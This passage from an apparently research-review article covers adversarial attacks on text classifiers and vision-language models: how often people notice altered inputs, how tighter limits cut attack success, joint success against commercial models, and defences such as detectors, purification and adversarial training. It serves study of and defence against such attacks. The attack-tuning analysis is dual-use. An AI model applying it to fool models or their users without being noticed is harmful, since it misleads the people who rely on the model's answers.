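The result is useful as a ranking. AnyAttack changed each colour value by an average of about 14 steps and M-Attack-V2 by about 10, although both had the same limit of 16. SSA-CWA changed the pictures slightly more than AnyAttack, but participants picked it much less often, so the ranking must depend on the pattern of the changes as well as their size.

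### Other studies of altered pictures

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), 330 participants flagged over 80% of pictures at ε = 8, compared with 27.4% in Zhao and colleagues' study at the same budget. They also flagged more than half at ε = 4, but almost always missed the smallest changes.

The design made detection easier. Participants first saw examples of an untouched picture, a strongly altered one and a barely altered one, so they knew what to look for. They then judged ten photographs of birds in five versions each, one untouched and four altered with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8. They could compare a picture with a cleaner version they remembered, which a chatbot user normally can't do. The attacks also differed, and noise may stand out more against the smooth backgrounds of many bird photographs. Participants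 missed the smallest changes, so they did not simply flag everything, though the high share of altered pictures, four in five, could have encouraged that.

Zhao and colleagues' result is probably closer to what a user would notice, while Redgrave and Czajka found that trained viewers can often see a change of 8 steps. Neither result supports treating ε = 8 or ε = 16 as invisible.

Attacks that recolour a picture or partly redraw it, with no set limit on pixel changes, also seem to be noticed. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. The 346 participants gave more than 34,000 ratings of how modified a picture looked. They first had to pass a colour-blindness test, because including colour-blind viewers would make recolouring seem less noticeable than it is. The task description avoided hinting at attacks,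 and attention checks filtered out careless participants.

The statistical test in *SCOOTER* is stricter than usual. A small study can easily find no significant difference between altered and untouched pictures simply because it has too few participants. Fazlija and colleagues instead require evidence that the difference is small. If R(x) is a person's rating of how modified picture x looks, an attack counts as imperceptible when

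|average R(x′) − average R(x)| ≤ Δ,

with Δ set to 0.2. None of the six attacks passed. This casts doubt on earlier claims that people hardly notice such changes, including the 2019 study in which crowd workers could barely pick out recoloured and retextured pictures after three seconds. Those workers had much less time to look, however, so both results could be right.

Some methods appear to hide their changes well. In a test of *IAP* (2025), an attack that alters only a small patch of the picture, 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered pictures with the originals side by side. They identified the altered picture in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for an older patch attack.

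Participants could also answer that both pictures looked clean, and most of them probably did, so the 4.2% should not be compared with the 50% that guessing would give on a two-way choice. Each person judged ten pairs from each attack, so the obvious patches from the older method may have made the faint ones look clean by comparison. In *AUV-Fusion* (2025), 100 volunteers compared 50 pairs of product photographs, and a score of 0.5 meant that people could not tell the altered picture from the original. This score is easier to interpret because people cannot lower it by declining to choose.

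### People who have not been warned

In nearly all these studies, participants knew they were looking for changes. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) began with 78 participants, mostly computing students, who did not know this. They asked them to work out why an image classifier was bad at telling cats from dogs. The participants saw the model's design and some of its training pictures, all of which contained an image-scaling attack. In this attack, a picture that looks like a dog at full size turns into a cat when the software shrinks it. The attack leaves small dots in the full-size picture, and the experimenters had chosen examples in which the dots were especially visible.

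Most participants ranked the training pictures as the most likely cause of the problem, but only two wrote that somebody had tampered with them, and another five mentioned noise. Others thought the sample was biased or the dogs had too many cat features. Afterwards, nearly half the participants claimed to have considered an attack, which suggests that people's later reports of suspicion are unreliable.

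Kelly and colleagues then explained the attack, including the dots, and showed participants seven more pictures, three of them altered. On average, participants flagged 57.29% of the altered pictures and 37.11% of the untouched ones, a d′ of about 0.51. Being told about the attack made people far more willing to suspect a picture, but they were not very good at choosing the right one. The rise from two people in 78 to 57% overstates the effect of telling them, because participants had to explain in their own words in the first task and tick pictures in the second.

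Of these studies, this one is the closest to the situation of a software designer looking for the cause of a model's failure. It is less informative about small colour changes, since the dots of a scaling attack look different. Most participants also had little professional experience.

None of the studies tested unwarned people who were using a chatbot with an altered picture. They would probably flag fewer pictures than the 27% to 42% in Zhao and colleagues' study, though a strange reply might make them look at the picture again. The students in Kelly and colleagues' study had a similar reason to look again, because their model was clearly failing. Most of them suspected the training pictures, but very few realised that somebody had tampered with them.

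## How much attack success is lost when inputs must be inconspicuous?

An attacker can make altered inputs harder to notice by accepting only closer rewordings or smaller colour changes, but fewer of those inputs will then fool the model. The loss varies widely. Stricter filters removed between 15% and 38% of the successful attacks on a visual dialog model, but 84% to 94% of those on text classifiers. Halving the allowed pixel change reduced an image attack's success by about a third on one commercial model and by almost nothing on another.

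### Stricter filters in visual dialog

Yu and Rieser ran BERT-Attack on the same 2,064 questions with four similarity thresholds.

| Similarity threshold s | Successful attacks | Human answer ranked first | Graded score | Mean reciprocal rank | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 50.0% | 59.6 | 63.8 | – |
| 0.1 | 219 | 44.6% | 53.9 | 54.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 215 | 44.6% | 54.1 | 54.8 | 0.72 |
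| 0.5 | 198 | 45.2% | 54.6 | 54.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 135 | 47.0% | 55.6 | 54.1 | 0.82 |

Raising the similarity threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 removed 84 of the 219 successful attacks, or 38%. Three quarters of that loss came between 0.5 and 0.7. The lower thresholds excluded few attacks because even at 0.1 the altered questions had an average similarity of 0.71 to the originals.

Mean reciprocal rank does not follow this pattern. A question scores 1 if the human answer ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third and so on, and the table gives the average times 100. This score was slightly lower at a threshold of 0.7 than at 0.1, although a stricter filter should protect it. The human answer stayed first more often at 0.7, so it must have ranked lower on the remaining questions, where its average reciprocal rank was about 0.13, compared with about 0.18 at 0.1. Yu and Rieser don't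 explain this. The search stops once the top answer changes, so it does not control how far the human answer falls.

In a second test, they added filters one at a time. BERT-Attack succeeded 224 times with no filters, 221 times with the part-of-speech filter, 198 times after they added a similarity threshold of 0.5, and 190 times after they added a grammar check. Together, the three filters removed 15% of the successes. Mean reciprocal rank again hardly changed, staying between 54.6 and 55.1.

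The stop-word list, which all four versions used, may weaken the attack more than these filters do. When Yu and Rieser let the attack replace stop words too, top-1 accuracy fell by 12.6% of its original value instead of 9.6%. This 3.0-point difference is larger than the 2.4 points by which the other three filters together reduced the drop.

### What the claimed trade-off rests on

Yu and Rieser write that the most effective attacks are also the easiest for people to detect. Their human ratings can't confirm this because they apparently cover only one threshold. Workers rated 198 altered questions, exactly the number of successful attacks at the 0.5 threshold. The 2022 version of the paper doesn't break the ratings down by threshold either.

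The claim rests on eight examples, two for each threshold. At 0.7, "Is it a large church?" became "Is it a big church?" At 0.1, "Is the picture outside?" became "Is the picture beyond?" and "Are they titled?" became "Are they untitled?" People would plausibly notice more of the changes at 0.1, but eight selected examples can't show how many more.

By majority vote, the original answer was still correct for 86.4% of the 198 questions at the 0.5 threshold, so about 171 were valid. The stricter threshold of 0.7 produced only 135 successful attacks in total, at least 36 fewer valid ones even if people had accepted them all. For a tester who needs only valid questions, 0.5 is therefore the better threshold. The study doesn't show which threshold is better for a tester who also needs the questions to look unaltered. Finding out would require people to judge altered questions from each threshold,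 mixed with ordinary ones.

### A much larger loss in text classification

Morris and colleagues used human judgement to set their constraints. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They then generated altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning. They applied these two limits and a grammar check to TextFooler and called the resulting attack TFAdjusted.

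The table compares the two attacks on BERT classifiers. The meaning ratings run from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree".

| Task | TextFooler success | TFAdjusted success | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
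| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The limit on word similarity accounts for much of the loss. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, success on long film reviews rose from 13.9% to 87.1%, with the sentence-similarity threshold still at 0.98. Removing only the sentence threshold raised success to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%. A sentence score is a weak filter for a long text, probably because one badly chosen word among 200 hardly changes the embedding. Yu and Rieser's tests of BERT-Attack included no limit on word similarity, so they did not measure the effect of the constraint that reduced TextFooler's success most. Their sentence thresholds are also not directly comparable with 0.98, because Morris and colleagues set theirs with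 a different encoder.

A second reason is the number of replaced words. TextFooler changed 18.9% of the words in the short reviews, which average about 20 words, so a typical attack replaced nearly four. All of them have to be acceptable. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimated how quickly this reduces the share of valid attacks. If people accept a single replacement with probability v, and replacements are independent, the chance that they accept all i replacements in a text is

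vⁱ.

People at least "somewhat agreed" that the meaning was preserved for 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 7% of BERT-Attack's. If replacements were independent, a TextFooler text with two replacements would have about a 6% chance of being valid, and one with three would have about a 1% chance. Averaged over the actual numbers of replacements, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and fewer than 2% of BERT-Attack's would be valid. If validity were the only added requirement, TextFooler's success rate would fall from 85–90% to about 3.5%. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements are not independent, and they expect the true figure to be lower because people are less forgiving of a sentence with several changes.

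Attacks on visual dialog questions mostly avoid this problem because they usually replace only one word. At a threshold of 0.5, about 69 of the 198 successful attacks only switched between British and American spelling, which almost any sensible filter would accept.

The dialog attack also started from a lower success rate than the text classification attacks. If all its successes were on the roughly 1,032 questions that the model had originally answered correctly, it succeeded on 21% of them at a threshold of 0.1 and 13% at 0.7. The 13% rate is within the range of TFAdjusted's success rates, 5% to 15%. The loss in text classification was so large mainly because the attacks had very high success rates under loose constraints.

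TFAdjusted's low success rates may still exaggerate how robust the classifiers are. Hauser and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues set each threshold where people agreed on average, which excludes acceptable replacements with lower scores. But TFAdjusted applies its constraints during the search, so it can look for another replacement when one is rejected. Hauser and colleagues discarded bad texts only after the search, so their 4% describes just the attacks that TextFooler found. A search restricted to valid texts could succeed more often.

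### Lenient constraints that looked like a better search

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than an earlier study did for its genetic algorithm. However, TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic algorithm required at least 0.75. To separate the effect of the search from that of the constraints, Morris and colleagues ran both searches on 1,000 short film reviews, once under TextFooler's original constraints and once under the stricter ones.

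| Search method | Success, TextFooler's constraints | Success, stricter constraints | Queries per review, stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.1% | 10.6% | 27 |
| Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Changing the constraints altered the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with less than four for changing the search. The genetic algorithm had the higher success rate under both sets of constraints, although with 1,000 reviews its 1.4-point lead under the stricter set could be chance. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from accepting worse texts, but TextFooler is still the more practical search for a tester who can send only a limited number of queries.

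### Smaller pixel budgets

For images, Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on 100 pairs of pictures at three pixel budgets.

| Model | Success, ε = 4 | Success, ε = 8 | Success, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

Reducing the budget (ε) from 16 to 8 lowered the attack's success rate by 24 percentage points on GPT-6 Astra but only two on Grok 4.7. At ε = 4, the attack lost most of its success on every model except Grok. Differences of around ten points between budgets mean little, because the results for ε = 16 vary between the paper's own tests. For example, the success rate on Astra is 68% in this test but 60% in the main table.

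These losses partly reflect the difficulty of transfer. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) measured how much success a tester with white-box access loses when the perturbation budget is small. The attack, on the open model Qwen3-VL, makes the embedding of each part of a picture resemble that of the same part of a target picture. An attempt counts as a success only if the model names the target object, confirms that it is present and denies that the original object is present. The attack succeeded on 8.7% of 469 pairs at ε = 2, 38.2% at ε = 4, 64.4% at ε = 8 and 72% at ε = 16.

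In the same study, a search for a particular written answer succeeded on only about 24% of pairs at ε = 4, and did no better with four times the budget. A tester who used only that method would have overestimated the model's robustness to small changes. On video, Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 35.9% of 128 pairs at ε = 1. Few viewers would likely notice such a small change, but the study did not test whether the attack still works after the compression that most videos go through.

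The measured loss also depends on what counts as success. In 80.6% of pairs at ε = 4, Qwen3-VL confirmed that the target object was present, about twice the share that met all three conditions. At ε = 8, it did so in 98.3%. Halving the budget from 8 to 4 therefore reduced success by about 18% on this looser measure, compared with about 40% when all three conditions were required. In 42.4% of pairs at ε = 4, the model confirmed the target but also named or acknowledged the original object, which Zhang and colleagues call partial replacement. Such a reply could mislead a user, but it counts as a failure under the stricter measure. The researchers used a language model to judge all the replies and did not compare its judgements with those of people.

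An attacker who will accept any error loses much less. In Zini and colleagues' untargeted tests, reducing the budget from 51 to about 13 lowered success by at most about four percentage points on each of the four open models. But 13 is still larger than the budgets Schlarmann and Hein needed for untargeted attacks, so these tests don't show where success begins to fall.

### Joint success for altered pictures

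An attacker of an honest user needs a picture that fools the model without the user noticing it. Let A be the attack success rate and H the share of altered pictures that viewers flag. If fooling the model and escaping the viewer are independent, the joint success is

J = A × (1 − H).

Viewers in Zhao and colleagues' study missed 72.6% of the altered pictures at ε = 8 and 58% at ε = 16. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeed 44% of the time at ε = 8 and 68% at ε = 16, so the share that both succeed and go unnoticed is about 32% (0.44 × 0.726) at ε = 8 and 39% (0.68 × 0.58) at ε = 16.

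| Model | Joint success, ε = 8 | Joint success, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% | 55% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71% | 58% |

The best budget depends on the model. The larger budget is better only if it raises the attack success rate by at least a quarter, because 0.726 is about 1.25 times 0.58. On Grok, the attack already worked on 98% of pairs at ε = 8, so a larger budget only made the changes easier to notice. Nobody measured how often viewers notice M-Attack-V2's changes at ε = 4, but that budget can't be the best of the three, because joint success would be at most 13% on Astra and 57% on Grok even if viewers missed every change.

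The best perturbation budget also depends on what the attacker needs. If Grok's reply must match every keyword for the target picture, the attack success rate rises from 40% at ε = 8 to 50% at ε = 16, but joint success is 29% at both.

### How far to trust the calculation

The assumption of independence hardly affects the results for Grok, but it matters for Astra. Joint success must lie between A − H and the smaller of A and 1 − H, however much the pictures that fool the model overlap with those that escape notice. For Grok, the range is 71% to 73% at ε = 8, and the value is exactly 58% at ε = 16. For Astra, the ranges are 17% to 44% at ε = 8 and 26% to 58% at ε = 16, so the ranking of the two budgets could be reversed.

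An attack's chance of succeeding and its chance of going unnoticed may not be independent. Zhao and colleagues observe that successful pictures tend to contain clearer shapes related to the target, which might also make them easier to spot. *VIP* (2025), which studied altering pictures to protect visual information from vision-language models, found that the visibility of changes depends strongly on texture and is highest in uniform areas. Its attack without a fixed pixel budget produced better-looking pictures than one with a budget of 51. If plain pictures are also easier or harder to attack, multiplying the two rates will give the wrong figure for attacks that both succeed and go unnoticed.

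Zhao and colleagues also warned the viewers, so joint success with ordinary users is probably closer to the attack success rate. If users noticed nothing, a larger budget would help the attacker whenever it fooled the model more often.

A less obvious problem is that the viewers were more cautious at ε = 16, where they flagged 2% of the untouched pictures, than at ε = 8, where they flagged 6.9%. This makes the larger budget look better than it should. The signal detection model used earlier for the viewing studies offers a rough correction. If F is the share of untouched pictures that viewers flag, they should flag a share

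H = Φ(d′ + z(F))

of the altered ones, where Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve below v. With d′ at 0.88 for ε = 8 and 1.85 for ε = 16, joint success at equal levels of caution would be as follows.

| Untouched pictures flagged | Astra, ε = 8 | Astra, ε = 16 | Grok, ε = 8 | Grok, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43% | 61% | 97% | 89% |
| 2% | 39% | 39% | 86% | 58% |
| 6.9% | 32% | 24% | 71% | 36% |
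| 21.4% | 20% | 10% | 45% | 14% |

The larger budget is better on Astra only for viewers who almost never suspect a picture. At 2% the budgets are equal, and for more suspicious viewers the smaller one is better. On Grok, the smaller budget is always better in the table. The first row is the least certain because it extrapolates the model well beyond the false-alarm rates that the study measured. But it may also best represent ordinary users, who have little reason to suspect the pictures they upload.

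### Reporting a curve instead of one rate

A single success rate does not show how often observers notice the altered inputs, so it can make a conspicuous attack look good. A tester can instead report a curve of attack success against detection. To produce it, the tester alters the same original inputs under several limits, such as pixel budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and tests every version on the model and on observers. Each limit gives one point, with detection on the horizontal axis and attack success on the vertical axis.

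The measure of detection should take false alarms into account, as d′ does. Testing the model and the observers on the same inputs lets the tester count how many inputs both fool the model and go unnoticed, without assuming that the two outcomes are independent.

The studies give only two points for each curve. TFAdjusted's d′ is calculated from the judges' overall accuracy of 58.8%, assuming they made both kinds of mistake equally often.

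| Attack and tested model | Limit | d′ | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on BERT, short film reviews | Original constraints | 1.07 | 86.6% |
| TFAdjusted on BERT, short film reviews | Stricter constraints | about 0.44 | 10.6% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | ε = 16 | 1.85 | 68% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | ε = 8 | 0.88 | 44% |
| M-Attack-V2 on Grok 4.7 | ε = 16 | 1.85 | 100% |
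| M-Attack-V2 on Grok 4.7 | ε = 8 | 0.88 | 98% |

When d′ was reduced by a little more than half, the text attack lost 88% of its success, compared with 35% for the image attack on Astra and 2% on Grok. The tasks are very different, but the results suggest that attackers can hide an effective change more easily in an image than in text.

A curve also allows a fair comparison of two attacks, since the better one succeeds more often at the same detection level. Zhao and colleagues' budget test allows an approximate comparison, using average colour change as a proxy for detection. On Astra, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% of pairs with an average change of about 6 steps, while the older M-Attack succeeded on 40% with about 8. M-Attack-V2's advantage on Astra therefore does not come simply from larger changes.

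When a tester can't run a viewing study, comparisons with familiar edits are more informative than the pixel budget alone. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 for its altered pictures at ε = 8. Cropping a picture by two pixels and resizing it gave 0.074, and saving it as a nearly lossless JPEG gave 0.006. The paper does not claim that its changes are invisible, because close inspection revealed them in a minority of pictures.

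A useful curve needs more data than these studies collected. Distinguishing a joint success rate of 32% from one of 39% would take at least about 360 different pictures at each budget. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 pairs per budget on the models, and each of their viewers judged only 25 altered pictures.

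## Can designers detect these inputs and repair the failures?

Designers can automatically check every question and picture for alterations, clean the pictures before the model processes them, or retrain the model so that fewer alterations fool it. In its own tests, one recent detector catches nearly all altered pictures and raises far fewer false alarms than people do, but those tests included no attacks designed to evade it. Retraining helps a model answer correctly about many altered pictures but makes it less accurate on ordinary ones.

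### Checks on the wording

The simplest way to check a text is with a grammar checker. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on 3,115 texts that TextFooler or a genetic algorithm had altered. It found more errors in 50% of the TextFooler texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm texts than in their originals. Some errors are a strong sign of an attack because people rarely make them. The wrong verb form after "to", as in "want to knew", occurred twice in the originals and 123 times in the altered texts. "A" before a plural, as in "a grates", rose from 20 cases to 294.

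Correcting the spelling can stop attacks that change single letters, such as DeepWordBug, which can turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that spelling correction filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful texts but only 7.31% of TextFooler's, which mostly contain real words.

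Neither check would help much with the altered questions in visual dialog, where a grammar check removed only a few of BERT-Attack's successful attacks. A strict checker would also raise false alarms, because ordinary users make mistakes too.

A language model can calculate how probable each word is given the words around it, and the designer can flag questions that contain a very improbable word. This might catch "Is it a loft screen?", but it would probably work less well against BERT-Attack, which chooses words that are probable in their position. It would also miss "colour", because that is an ordinary word. The designer can repair that failure without detecting it, by converting every question to American spelling before the model processes it. This would undo the switches between British and American spelling, which were about a third of the successful changes in Yu and Rieser's study.

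### Checks on the picture

Many checks on pictures rely on attacks being fragile. An attack combines many small colour changes, and slight processing, such as adding noise, can disrupt the combination. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured this fragility on LLaVA, an open vision-language model with a standard CLIP encoder. Random noise moved the embeddings of altered pictures much further than those of ordinary ones.

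A detector can use this difference. Let f be the image encoder and a₁, …, aₙ a set of slight changes to a picture. The picture's stability is

S(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ cos(f(x), f(aⱼ(x))),

and a low value suggests an attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, combine stability with a check for mismatch between the picture and a fixed list of general descriptions. A CLIP-style model gives each description a similarity score. An attack may produce an unusual pattern of scores even when the highest one looks plausible. If r(x) is the list of scores for a picture and r̄ the average list for ordinary pictures, the mismatch is

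R(x) = (r(x) − r̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r(x) − r̄),

where Σ describes how the scores vary together across ordinary pictures. A deviation counts for more if ordinary pictures rarely show it. A small neural network combines these and other signals. The detector worked well on the kinds of attack in its training data and still worked on others, though apparently less well.

Other methods check the model's replies. *VALD* (2026) compares the replies a model gives to several slightly changed versions of a picture. A first check that takes little compute lets most ordinary pictures skip this comparison, but the more pictures skip it, the more attacks the method may miss. *PDA* (2026) splits a caption into claims about the main subject, the number of subjects, a key object, a relation and the scene. It then asks a vision-language model about each claim and corrects the caption where the answers conflict with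 it.

Comparing replies fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *VALD* warns that its method may then settle on the wrong answer and gives the example of a very noisy picture of two motorcycles. Attacks on the image encoder probably cause the same problem, because the caption and the answers to follow-up questions all depend on the same altered embeddings.

Partial failures should be easier to catch. In Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar's tests, attacks often made a model confirm a false object but still acknowledge the real one. A few follow-up questions might expose that contradiction. The system also has to act on what it finds, since OpenAI's o3 sometimes mentioned artefacts and still gave the attacker's answer.

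### Detection and false alarms together

A detector that often flags ordinary pictures is hard to use, even if it catches every attack. Raising the alarm threshold doesn't always help, because if the detector scores an ordinary picture as more suspicious than an altered one, any threshold that lets the ordinary picture through also lets the altered one through.

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) uses two tests. Three small programs score the internal responses of a CLIP encoder. If their average score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier must then confirm the alarm using the same responses.

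They tested the detector on attacks with a pixel budget of 3 and on 100,000 ordinary pictures. It caught 99.97% of the altered pictures that fooled the CLIP classifier and flagged 27 of the ordinary ones. The table compares it with TTP, the strongest of the earlier detectors they tested, and with the people in Zhao and colleagues' viewing study. The last column assumes that one picture in 1,000 is altered.

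| Observer | Altered pictures flagged | Ordinary pictures flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and Yang's detector, ε = 3 | 99.97% | 0.027% | 79% |
| TTP, ε = 3 | 95.56% | 0.089% | 52% |
| People, ε = 16 | 42% | 2% | 2% |

The test conditions favoured Wan and Yang's detector. It read the internal responses of the encoder that the attacks targeted, and it was trained on attacks with the same pixel budget as those in the test. The test used a picture classifier, not a dialog model. Attacks on commercial dialog models use other encoders and larger budgets, so the test doesn't show how many of them the detector would catch.

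The false-alarm rate also depends on how the designer sets the threshold. Suppose the designer uses the highest score among n randomly chosen ordinary pictures. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is above α is then at most

(1 − α)ⁿ.

With 3,000 pictures, the designer can be about 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. Wan and Yang apply a more general version of this rule to 50,000 pictures. The guarantee holds only if users' pictures resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A threshold based on photographs could cause many false alarms on screenshots or medical scans.

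### Why reliable detection is hard

Detecting an altered picture seems easier than answering correctly about it, because the detector only has to raise an alarm. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a system either flags a picture or assigns it to a category, and it meets two conditions:

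- It puts every ordinary picture in the right category without flagging it.
- After any change within the pixel budget ε, it either flags the picture or still puts it in the right category.

In theory, such a system can serve as a classifier that is always right for changes of up to ε/2. Given a picture z, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of z until it finds one that the system doesn't flag, then returns that picture's category.

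To see why the answer is right, suppose z is an altered version of the ordinary picture x that differs from it by at most ε/2. The search always finds something, because x is within range and the system doesn't flag it. Any picture it finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x, so by the second condition the system must classify it correctly.

A perfect detector for changes of up to 8 steps would therefore imply a perfect classifier for changes of up to 4. Nobody could run this classifier, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels can have more than 10^143,000 versions within 4 steps. But the result is useful for checking published claims, because robust classifiers have proved very hard to build. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The attacks used to test those 12 detectors were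 probably too weak.

Wan and Yang's 99.97% is consistent with Tramèr's result, because the attacks they tested were designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector. Designers should test any defence against attackers who know how it works. A detector that fails such a test could still stop some altered pictures, since a person who posts one online may not know which services will check it.

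### Cleaning the picture

A designer can also clean every picture without first deciding whether it is suspicious. Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of doing this against M-Attack-V2 at a budget of 16. One, JPEG compression, discards fine detail. The other, diffusion purification (DiffPure), adds noise to the picture and then uses an image generator to remove it. The more noise it adds, the more of the picture the generator has to redraw.

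| Model | Attack success, no cleaning | After JPEG | After mild purification | After strong purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 72% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 68% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 82% | 56% | 8% |

The success rates without cleaning come from a separate test in the same paper. All three models are much older than the GPT-6 models in the paper's main tests, so cleaning may affect current models differently.

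JPEG compression made almost no difference to the attacks' success on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Strong purification stopped nearly all the attacks, but it comes close to regenerating the picture. A low attack success rate doesn't mean the model described the original picture correctly, since a description that fits neither the original nor the target counts as a failed attack.

Zhao and colleagues did not report how much purification worsens results on ordinary pictures. Strong purification would probably damage small print, faces and other details that users ask about.

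Adding random noise to a picture takes less computation than also redrawing it. Malik and colleagues found that the noise raised LLaVA's performance on altered pictures from near zero to about the level of robustly trained models, while performance on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The noise partly reversed the attack's effect on the encoder, raising the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of altered pictures and their originals from 0.53 to 0.71.

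Adding noise to the picture still helped when the attacker had prepared for it by optimising the picture over many noisy versions, but Malik and colleagues report that it doesn't protect against attackers who fully know the defence. Warning the model in the prompt that the picture might be altered barely helped.

### Training the model on altered pictures

Adversarial training changes the model itself. For each training picture x with question q and right answer y, the designer searches for the most damaging change within the pixel budget, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the right answer more probable despite that change. The goal is to choose θ to

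maximise the average of min log P_θ(y | x + δ, q), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where the minimum is over all permitted changes δ. In practice, a short search stands in for the exact minimum. Malik and colleagues used three steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 4. Five steps worked no better.

They built several versions of LLaVA, most of which differed only in the image encoder:

- CLIP is the standard encoder, with no adversarial training.
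- FARE is a CLIP encoder with further adversarial training that keeps its embeddings close to the original ones, so that it can replace CLIP in an existing model.
- ViT-B/16 (AT) had adversarial training only on ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into categories.
- AdvXLCLIP-L had adversarial training on a very large collection of pictures and captions from the web.

In the last version in the table, the language model and the module that connects it to AdvXLCLIP-L were also adversarially trained. The attacks were white-box, with a budget of 8. Caption scores are averages over two collections and question scores over four, with 500 pictures from each collection.

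| Encoder | Captions, ordinary pictures | Captions, altered pictures | Questions, ordinary pictures | Questions, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, rest of model also trained | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L did better than FARE on both ordinary and altered pictures. Malik and colleagues attribute this to its adversarial training on pictures paired with text, because ViT-B/16 (AT), which was trained only on category labels, did badly. But the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the kind of training data from the effect of its amount, and ViT-B/16 (AT) is also a smaller encoder.

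Training the rest of the model added about four percentage points on questions about altered pictures but only two points on captions. It may also reduce performance on ordinary captions more than the table shows. Malik and colleagues report an average of 92.1, but their separate results for the two collections average 88.8.

Adversarial training of the language model failed with a standard CLIP encoder. The caption score on ordinary pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, while performance on altered pictures stayed near zero. The encoder did not change during training, so the language model kept receiving badly distorted embeddings. It may have learned to rely less on the picture, which would explain why it also got worse on ordinary ones.

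The robust encoder also resisted targeted attacks. With standard CLIP, nearly all attempts to make LLaVA produce a chosen caption succeeded after 10,000 search steps. FARE blocked some attacks at a budget of 4 but failed against most at a budget of 8. The versions with AdvXLCLIP-L blocked most at both budgets. This test used only 25 pictures, with three target captions each.

### What does robustness cost on ordinary pictures?

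The most robust version answered 49.4% of questions about ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 54.5% for standard CLIP. If every error matters equally, the robust version gives more right answers overall only when more than about one picture in seven is altered. For the version with AdvXLCLIP-L but no further adversarial training, the threshold is about one in eleven. Altered pictures are probably much rarer than that in ordinary use. Lower accuracy on ordinary pictures may still be worth accepting if an attacker's chosen answer would do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

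How much performance the robust versions lose depends on the task. On questions that require reading text in a picture, standard CLIP scored 42.9%, AdvXLCLIP-L 39.0%, FARE 31.0% and ViT-B/16 (AT) 9.8%. On questions about whether an object is in the picture, the most robust version scored 84.8 out of 100, close to standard CLIP's 86.4.

These results come from a model with about seven billion parameters, so they don't show what drawbacks the same training would have for a large commercial model. Robust training also left many failures. At a budget of 8, the best version still lost about two fifths of its accuracy.

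### Do the training examples have to be realistic?

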